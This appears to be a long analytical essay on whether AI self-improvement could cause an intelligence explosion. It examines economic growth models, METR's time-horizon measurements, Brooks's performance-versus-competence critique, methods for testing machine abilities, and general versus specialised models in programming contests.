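Kelly argued that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially. He said that AI systems were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten, though the experts he asked admitted that they had no metric for intelligence. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each new level needs exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponentially growing effort adds levels at a steady pace. Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an explosion.

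Kurzweil's answer does not show that progress is slow, because it leaves open how large an improvement each level represents. Walsh had warned that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if the scale is logarithmic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as multiplying a model's capability by a constant, so a linear rise in the index counts as exponential growth in capability. It also reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 per year.

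Most economic models of an explosion measure efficiency, which avoids the problem of defining intelligence. Ord points out that these models describe something different from what Good had in mind. If AI systems that match human researchers become cheaper to run, a company can run more of them, but none is more intelligent than before. He calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something like a lower limit on what could happen, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

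### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best evidence for diminishing returns comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers it took to achieve it. For decades, engineers had doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the time of the study, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found the same tendency in agriculture and medicine.

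These results fit Kelly's view better than Chollet's. Progress in chips was exponential, not linear, but the industry had to keep increasing its research effort to sustain it. They don't refute premise 4, however, because they come from industries in which people did the research. A standard economic model, which Ord sets out, shows why this matters:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

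Here $A$ is the efficiency of the technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is less than 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as $A$ rises. If $L$ stays the same and $\beta$ is positive, percentage growth in $A$ slows. Faster chips do not increase $L$ by themselves, so keeping growth steady requires continually adding researchers, as Bloom and colleagues found the chip industry had done.

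More efficient AI does create more AI researchers, because the same computers can run more copies. If $C$ is the available computing power and AI does all the research, then $L=CA$ and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

$k$ is now $1+\lambda-\beta$, which is more than 1 whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency makes ideas harder to find, which by itself would cut percentage growth by 29%. But it also doubles the workforce, which by itself would raise percentage growth by 52%. Together, the two effects raise it by about 7%, so progress accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.7 instead, percentage growth falls by about 7% with each doubling, so progress does not accelerate.

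In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that proponents of the hypothesis had not justified their assumptions about growth. He cited bottlenecks, physical limits and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and concluded that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had answered these objections. The criticism is fair, since neither estimated anything like $\lambda$ or $\beta$, but the fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion.

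### An explosion in software alone

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered whether AI progress could accelerate sharply through better software, without more chips. This would be the fastest route because a company can use a better program immediately, whereas chip factories take years to build.

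Their condition for acceleration uses the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$, the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. A fully automated research process speeds up if $r$ is greater than 1, and progress gradually fades if $r$ is less than 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same condition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who estimate from historical data on three areas of AI research that $r$ is between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that the pace of progress would reach ten times today's in about a year and a half if AI did all the research, $r$ stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared.

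Those are large assumptions, and the result is sensitive to $r$. In the simplest version of the model, researchers never duplicate work, and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. That growth rate then takes about 1.7 years to rise tenfold if $r$ is 1.9, but 4.9 years if $r$ is 1.2. Chan and colleagues say that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. The historical data also come from a period of rapidly growing computing power, which a software-only explosion would not have.

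AI researchers need computing power both for experiments and for running the AI that thinks about them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily AI thinking can replace experiments, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop self-improvement. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, extra thinking is of little use without extra chips. This resembles Chollet's argument that a better brain is of little use without better surroundings.

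Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. But researchers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might learn to make these predictions better. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because only the companies know how large their useful experiments are.

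Cunningham and colleagues make Chollet's general point about bottlenecks more precise. They think AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. As with Amdahl's law, making half of the process free would only halve the total cost. Other improvements have little room to grow. For example, code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can at most double in speed. They therefore expect "growth spurts" that stall when the part AI hasn't improved becomes the main cost, unless AI learns to improve that part too.

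### How long each round takes

The equation with $k=2$ reaches infinity because it treats improvement as continuous. Real improvements arrive in steps, and Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can take three months or more. Ord shows that if every round of the loop takes at least some fixed time, a system can complete only finitely many rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability can never become infinite by that date, whatever the value of $k$.

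For infinite growth in a finite time, the rounds must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into it. Ord illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, published in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

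$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=4\text{ years}.$$

Now suppose no doubling can take less than a week, because engineers still have to make and install the chips. The doublings would stop getting shorter after about four years, and growth would then be ordinary exponential growth, with one doubling a week.

Ord's result counts against a literal singularity, which he doubts anyone in the field expects. It is much less reassuring about very fast growth. If ability in the $k=2$ case instead rises in steps, with each round adding the square of the current level, a system that starts at 1 reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million after five rounds. If each round took three months, that would take 15 months. The danger of a loop therefore depends on how much each round adds as well as how long the round takes.

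Eth and Davidson suggest that training runs need not stay long, because better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training more efficient. A company could use the savings to finish sooner or, as developers have often done, to train a larger model in the same three months.

### METR's time horizons

Kelly could find no measure on which AI performance was growing exponentially, but METR has since produced one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They measured each model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

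METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, extended the test. Horizons rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. The doubling time was about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. These rates correspond to growth by factors of about 3.6 and 17 a year.

These figures are less exact than they look. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. By May it had added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It can therefore no longer tell whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

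The horizon could also rise sharply without a comparable improvement in the ability to solve hard problems. A person who can work productively for a month can often do so for a year, by noticing and correcting mistakes. A machine that learned to do the same might complete tasks of almost any length. Even so, Kelly's statement that there was "zero evidence" of exponential improvement no longer holds. His narrower claim, that exponential effort lies behind whatever progress there is, has held up much better.

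### Spending or self-improvement?

A graph of rising AI ability cannot show whether AI is improving itself, because developers have also been buying more computing power and hiring more staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. If both figures are right, more than half of the growth in effective computing power came from using more chips. Much of the algorithmic progress also came from spending. Staff numbers at leading companies doubled or tripled each year, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

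The shorter doubling time since 2024 is weak evidence of self-improvement. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic adopted, so AI's own work can hardly explain a speed-up that began in 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the causes by asking what would happen if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would still get faster as the systems improved. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that research effort and efficiency have grown at about the same rate, so research effort must double each time efficiency does to keep progress at a constant rate. With the number of researchers and chips fixed, a 4.5-point gain must therefore make researchers twice as productive to maintain that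 rate, or about 15% more productive per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported becoming four times as productive with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, but reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

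They call this a rough calculation that could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and nothing else changed, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the reported gain would exceed it.

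A recent change may also not show up in an average over 16 points. Suppose that the first ten points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to four times. Each of the last six would then have increased productivity by about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues do think the return is increasing. Chan and colleagues rely on the 16-point calculation and expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold.

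Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In an article the same month called *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam judged that OpenAI's models had made no clear gains on the company's real research tasks. METR later estimated, however, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year. That doubling could be a one-off gain from automating routine work. Only further increases, without matching growth in staff and chips, would show that self-improvement was sustaining the acceleration.

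Spending can form a separate feedback loop. Better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which developers use to buy chips and data for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation because it is slower, but include it in their theory, where it could produce an acceleration even if AI did no research. The size of the economy limits this loop. If spending on AI began at 1% of an economy and tripled every year, it would exceed the whole economy in just over four years, unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Local opposition can slow the loop long before then. In the first three months of 2026, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

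Even a real acceleration might not extend to intelligence in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the research loop to speed up. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming, mathematics and making its own training more efficient, where a computer can check the results, but much more slowly at work that is harder to check.

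## Performance, competence and words with several meanings

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure how well AI systems do on particular tests. People have to judge what these results imply about a system's wider abilities, and Brooks thought they usually judged badly. His distinction between performance and competence concerns the step from seeing a machine do one thing to believing it can do many.

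### Brooks and the Frisbee photograph

Brooks argued in MIT Technology Review that it is a mistake to watch a machine do a task and assume that it has the related abilities a person would have. Such inferences usually work when we make them about people. In his example, a visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger for directions and gets a confident, sensible answer, so the visitor asks her how to pay on the buses too. Mercier (2026) reports a study in which participants accurately predicted another person's arithmetic performance from information about that person.

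Anyone who can caption Brooks's example photograph of people playing Frisbee can also answer questions about how far a person can throw one, how many people usually play, and whether the weather is good enough for it. The programs of 2017 could only produce the caption, and had no knowledge of what a person was or that parks are usually outdoors. Brooks calls the caption "performance" and the wider ability that observers infer from it "competence".

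Almost everyone who can caption the photograph can also answer the questions, but in 2017 none of the programs that could caption it could answer them. Captioning the photograph is good evidence of being able to answer the questions only in a population where the two abilities go together. For the same reason, IQ scores mean little outside the human population.

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, had already argued that chess programs had "nowhere near human level competence at chess". Programs on ordinary laptops outplayed every human, but they could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, and they could help a student only as a sparring partner. Brooks also described a program that could label a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. It had no rule about where a baby's eyes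 and feet belong, so it might have labelled a grotesque collage of body parts as a baby, and it could not have told a robot where to hold a baby's bottle.

It sounds odd to say that a program that wins every game is not competent at chess. The claim makes sense only if competence includes explaining and teaching, and an intelligence explosion may require neither. A machine that designed better machines but could not explain its designs would still start Good's process. Brooks's argument is stronger as a warning about evidence, because a program's victory over Kasparov is weak evidence of how close machines are to doing anything else.

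His examples are out of date, since language models that accept images can now answer his questions about the Frisbee players. His warning still applies to these models, but a critic has to find out what they can't do instead of assuming they have the same limits as the programs of 2017.

### When failure hides ability

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s to separate what speakers know about their language (competence) from how they use it (performance). His purpose was almost the opposite of Brooks's, since he used it to describe people who know more than they show, while Brooks applied it to machines that can do less than they seem to. For example, an English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the correct form, and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses probably knows the grammar but has run out of memory.

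The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied Chomsky's version of the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a method from research on infants. Babies who drop their favourite toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This test does not depend on their hands, and it suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

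Firestone wanted equally fair tests for machines. Researchers could give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or choose different materials to suit each. In one of his examples, image classifiers confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people picked the machine's label more often than they would have by chance. The similarity is modest, but it makes the machine's answer look less bizarre.

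Fair tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers once raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language, in case only his vocal tract had kept him from speaking. He learned some signs but not the grammar. Firestone found a similar case in machine vision, where Kim and colleagues had trained nine image-recognition networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but did little or no better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People and machines had the same two answers to choose from, and giving the machines human limitations would hardly have helped, so Firestone took the difference in ability to be real.

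Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in Brooks's direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model has succeeded without the ability being tested, as when a student cheats in an exam, but seldom that it has failed despite having the ability, as when a well-prepared student panics. Hu and Frank, for example, tested whether language models can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". The models often did worse when the researchers asked them which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each. The question tested the ability to judge sentences explicitly as well as grammar.

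People can also judge machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Brooks's chess player, who explains why good moves are good, may be an example, since strong players often choose a move by intuition and find the reasons afterwards.

Brooks later applied his distinction to language models in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that they "cannot reason at all" because they are not doing what people do when they reason. Millière and Rathkopf object to this type of argument, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. A machine that has memorised a huge table of sums cannot add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but a machine with a general method for addition can, even if people use a different method. Whether a machine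 has a general method is the better standard for judging superintelligence, since nobody expects a machine that surpasses humans to think exactly as they do. Applying that standard to a particular model still requires finding out whether it has a general method or something closer to a table.

### Suitcase words

Brooks thought that language encourages the mistake. He borrowed the term "suitcase word" from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for a word that carries many meanings. His main example was "learning". Learning to use chopsticks, learning the tune of a new song, learning to write code and learning one's way around a city are very different experiences. When readers see a headline saying that a machine has learned something, they imagine a person learning it.

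An argument can slide from one meaning to another without anyone noticing:

1. A program has learned to play Go.
2. Anyone who can learn Go can learn other difficult things.
3. The program will therefore soon learn other difficult things.

In the first line, "learned" means that a training process, built by engineers for the purpose, adjusted the program's parameters until it won more games. The second line is plausible because people carry skills and understanding from one subject to the next. Brooks noted that human players can also cope with a small change in the rules, whereas AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not. The conclusion follows only if the program learns as people do, and the first line gives no reason to think it does.

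"Intelligence" can cause the same trouble in the argument for an explosion:

1. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
2. More intelligent designers build better machines.
3. More intelligent beings get their way.

Chess victories and exam results may support the first line if "intelligent" means good at difficult intellectual tasks. The second line requires skill at AI research, and the third requires skill at strategy and persuasion. Evidence for one of these abilities is not automatically evidence for the others. Good's definition avoids this shift in meaning because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Under that definition, however, success at any single activity is weak evidence that such a machine is close.

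Cegłowski had made a similar complaint about "general intelligence". MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that a lot of "low-grade futurism" depends on changing a term's meaning partway through an argument, but denies that Bostrom's argument does. A term can be vague and still keep the same meaning throughout, and MIRI claims that the substance of the argument can be stated without the phrase "general intelligence". Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines should also help with planning and invention, which help to win conflicts.

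This defence is reasonable, and it replaces the suitcase word with specific claims, as Brooks's warning requires. Some of those claims, such as MIRI's point that more working memory helps with almost every demanding mental task, still rest on correlations among people. Chalmers's version is safer because it replaces intelligence with a specific capacity, such as programming ability.

The same test applies to critics, because "reasoning" is as much a suitcase word as "learning". It can mean reaching a correct conclusion through several steps, knowing why each step is valid, or following the same process as a human mind. Brooks's claim that language models do not reason is plausible in the third sense, but in the first sense it conflicts with the many multi-step problems they solve.

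### Imagining magic

Brooks also objected to the way people talk about machines that do not yet exist. He cited the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's observation that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and imagined handing Isaac Newton an iPhone that played music and displayed Newton's own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton could not have explained the device, so he would not have known its limits. He might have expected it to work forever, as a prism does, or wondered whether it could turn lead into gold.

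When Brooks questioned what artificial general intelligence could do, people told him that he did not understand how powerful it would be. He called this faith, because nobody can refute a claim about a technology whose properties are completely unknown. In an interview with Econlib (2018), he said this was why he could not argue with Bostrom. The interviewer, Russ Roberts, had once told Bostrom that his superintelligence resembled a medieval idea of God, but he pointed out to Brooks that the believers "could be right". Brooks answered that every technology so far has had limits.

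The reply is true but doesn't show where the limits are. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, answering another critic, argues that an AI "need not be magical or all-powerful" to have the kind of advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees. Newton's case supports the believers as much as it supports Brooks. In his longer, original essay, Brooks (2017) asks whether Newton would have guessed that the phone could let him talk to people anywhere in the world, which it can. Someone who does not understand a technology is likely to miss some of its real powers as well as imagine false ones.

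Brooks's complaint is strongest when no observation could count against a claim, such as the claim that a superintelligence would find a way round any obstacle. It does not apply to every claim about future AI. Researchers can try to measure how well models do AI research or whether returns to research effort are falling, and they may get an unwelcome answer. Brooks himself made a checkable claim in the same essay. He wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, a claim that no longer holds.

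### The outside view

Cegłowski went further and offered a reason to reject the argument even without finding a flaw in it. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. Someone taking what he called the inside view examines the visitors' reasons and might, after an hour, find them irrefutable. Someone taking the outside view notices their robes, their remote compound and their habit of speaking in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult.

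In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski argued that belief in superintelligence fails this second test. He likened it to a religion, with a being that has the powers of God, a coming apocalypse, a promise of immortality and an urgent need for money. Brooks made the same comparison, calling belief in the singularity a "techno religion" whose followers had set the day of salvation for 2029. Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it was fun to think about and completely impossible to test by experiment.

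At most, the resemblance to religion explains why people might hold the belief even if it were false, which makes the number and enthusiasm of believers weaker evidence. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski gives the example of flight. Many people had wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. The way to win the bet was to study the engineering. Similarly, medicine works even though it promises to heal the sick, as religion does.

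Cegłowski based a better argument on an idea from the blogger Scott Alexander. When Alexander was young, he read "alternative" histories by cranks and found each one convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing too. Since the histories contradicted one another, he decided he could not trust his sense of being convinced. Arithmetic shows why this is sensible. Suppose a strange claim has a 1% chance of being true, and its supporters would persuade you 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. Being persuaded multiplies the odds by only $0.9/0.6=1.5$, which raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%.

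If you instead see evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, such as a measurement that hostile experts have repeated, the probability rises to about 50%. So the outside view is useful to listeners who cannot judge an argument, but much less useful to those who can test it. MIRI similarly writes that a good argument makes the arguer's crankish appearance largely irrelevant, but this assumes that the listener can recognise a good argument, and Cegłowski doubted that he could.

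The outside view also depends on the comparison a person chooses. MIRI answers the charge of crankishness by naming established researchers who took advanced AI seriously, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Cegłowski opens his talk with another comparison, the Los Alamos physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. That worry sounded apocalyptic too, but he called it legitimate, and the physicists settled it by calculation. He could fairly say that nobody had comparable laws for minds, but that is a reason to be uncertain about superintelligence rather than to dismiss it.

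### How to test for competence

Brooks's distinction is weak in that it does not specify which competence a machine lacks, so a critic can apply it to any success after the fact. A critic might object that a chess program cannot hold a conversation, then object that a program that can hold one does not really understand. The Frisbee example was better because Brooks listed questions he thought a program would fail, and anyone could later put them to a machine.

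Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 NeurIPS lecture, proposes a more systematic approach that borrows methods from the study of babies and animals. She asks researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, run control experiments, vary the test, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, study errors, and publish negative results.

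Her model for control experiments is the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry judged his abilities genuine, partly because he could perform when his trainer was absent. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. A horse that could count would have succeeded in both conditions, but Hans was reading people's expressions to know when to stop. The bare accusation of "mere performance" lacks a test like this, in which the two explanations predict different results.

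#### Altered alphabets

Varying a test can show that a skill is narrow. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver must change the string pqrs in the same way that abc changes to abd. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then gave GPT models the same puzzles with an invented alphabet, in which some letters swapped places or symbols replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies.

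Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models did badly without a tool that runs code. They reported that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could write and run code. Whether this counts as competence depends on the purpose of the test. Someone studying the model's own processing might exclude the tool, but someone asking what an AI system could do in a laboratory should allow it.

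#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A 2025 study by Mitchell's group looked for shortcuts in another way. The researchers tested people and three leading models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini, on a set of puzzles called ConceptARC. The puzzles are similar to Chollet's ARC tasks but simpler, and each is built around one concept, such as inside and outside. The solver had to produce the missing grid and state the rule. The models received each grid as an array of numbers representing colours.

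When the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Otherwise, they gave rules that did not fit the examples, or that fitted them but missed the concept. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini used the numerical colour codes, which were arbitrary and never seen by people.

The stated rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, so they probably reveal something about how the models solved the puzzles. A sharper test would be to change the colour codes, for example by making red 7 instead of 2. A person looking at the colours would notice no difference, but a model that relied on the numbers might give a different answer.

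The same study also found that models given pictures instead of numbers produced far fewer correct grids, but sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed because they had misjudged the size of the grid. An accuracy score would overestimate the models' grasp of the concepts when they were given numbers and underestimate it when they were given pictures.

#### Evidence of general methods

Other tests have found abilities that extend well beyond the original examples. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, in which the verb has to agree with a noun many words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people did better than language models on the hardest cases. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In 2023 he put a few examples in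 the models' prompts, and the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had been given.

Researchers can sometimes look inside a network to see whether it has a general method. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They found that a network first memorises answers and later forms an algorithm that works for sums it has never seen. Even then, its test scores stay poor until further training removes the memorised answers, which interfere with the algorithm. During that period, a test of performance alone would miss the competence. The evidence is unusually clear, but it comes from a tiny network and a simple task, and nobody can yet read the methods of a large language model so completely.

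Extra computing time can reveal ability too. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a language model that can go over a problem internally as many times as the user chooses before it answers. In one problem, someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars, and the model had to identify what was too big. After a few passes it favoured "jars", but after more passes it correctly favoured "glow sticks". Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the early failure came from too little computation rather than a lack of ability.

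This reasoning needs limits, as Brooks's does. Otherwise defenders can blame any failure on a lack of time, tools or examples, just as critics can dismiss any success as mere performance. Millière and Rathkopf reasonably propose excusing a failure if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that produce the system's successes. Researchers then have to demonstrate the cause, for instance by supplying the missing time or examples and seeing whether the failure disappears.

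#### Unfamiliar settings and human help

The competence that matters for an intelligence explosion is the ability to do AI research in conditions that nobody has prepared. Brooks argues in his three laws that success in a closed world such as chess is little evidence of competence in open ones. A self-driving car may encounter a tornado, a tumbleweed or a sheet of polystyrene blowing across the road. Human drivers handle such events with abilities unrelated to driving, but a car without those abilities needs training for each one. Research is also an open world. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, for example, the Claude agents scored highly, but their result did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

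Brooks also warns that people often supply part of the intelligence they attribute to a machine. A search engine offers ten results and the user picks the useful one. He says remote workers helped San Francisco's driverless cars out of trouble every couple of minutes, and that staff in India watched videos from supposedly automatic shops to see what customers had put in their baskets. Like the people who questioned Clever Hans, a researcher working with an AI agent may guide it without meaning to, by choosing a promising problem or stopping it at the right moment. A direct test is to give agents the same research problems with and without human help and compare the results.

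## Do general-purpose language models refute the claim that general intelligence is a myth?

When Chollet and Kelly denied in 2017 that general intelligence exists, the AI systems they could point to each did one kind of job. Today a single language model can write a program, translate a contract and solve a mathematics olympiad problem. Whether this refutes them depends on what their denial means, and it can be read in at least four ways.

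1. No mind can solve all possible problems.
2. Different abilities do not rise together.
3. Human minds are specialised.
4. No single system will outperform specialised ones.

No language model could refute the claim that no mind solves all possible problems, because that is a mathematical result about every program.

Language models also provide little evidence about whether human minds are specialised, which depends on how people's brains evolved and develop. But they weaken Chollet's broader claim that every intelligent system is specialised for one category of problem, because a single model can attempt most of the intellectual work that people do in writing. That ability could still be called a speciality, but it would be a very broad one.

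The other two claims are about how systems perform, so language models can test them directly.

### Generalists against specialists

Kelly made his version of the claim in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, quoted here from the copy on his site, The Technium: "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions." He thought a general mind would do many things passably and none of them very well.

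The prediction that a general-purpose AI would do nothing very well has failed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while working entirely in ordinary language. A year earlier, AlphaProof and a companion geometry program, both built for mathematics, had scored 28 points, enough for silver. This is only a rough comparison of a generalist with specialists, because the problems were different and Google had prepared Gemini for the contest.

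Programming contests allow a closer comparison of general and specialized models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI systems on Codeforces, a website that holds contests and rates the competitors. The general model o1 had a rating of 1673. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming problems to make a specialist, o1-ioi, which had a rating of 1807. Discarding solutions that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and a full hand-built strategy for choosing among many attempts raised it to 2214. The later general model o3 reached 2724 without a hand-built strategy, which put it in the top 0.2% of competitors.

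OpenAI's o3 also outscored the specialist on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. The specialist competed under the official rules and scored 213 out of 600. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, and it scored about 396, above the gold threshold of roughly 360. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check its faster one. This checking replaced part of the strategy that engineers had designed for the specialist.

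But o3 was a newer model with much more training. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi isolates the effect of specialisation, which added 541 rating points. Specialising a given model helps, as Kelly's rule implies, but a better general model can still overtake a specialised one.

A year and a half later, specialist models had regained the lead on one measure but not on another. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of NVIDIA's general models specifically for contests and tested them on the IOI 2025 problems.

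| Model | Type | Score with one attempt per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General, small | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | The same model, specialised | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General, large | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | The same model, specialised | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 56.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | General | 66.0% |

Specialisation more than doubled the small model's score, raising it above the large general model's. Yet two general models from other developers beat both specialists. The specialists did much better when they could submit 50 solutions per problem and learn from the scores, and the larger one then scored 502 points out of 600. Ficek and colleagues later tuned a version for IOI 2026. It scored 535.4, against 498.27 for the best human contestant, although the run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it.

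These specialists also relied heavily on a general model. They were trained on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3% on the one-attempt test, more than either of them. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had earlier reached the gold-medal standard with gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, by adding a contest-specific method for generating and selecting answers. It is hard to say whether that system counts as general or specialised.

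#### Chess and proteins

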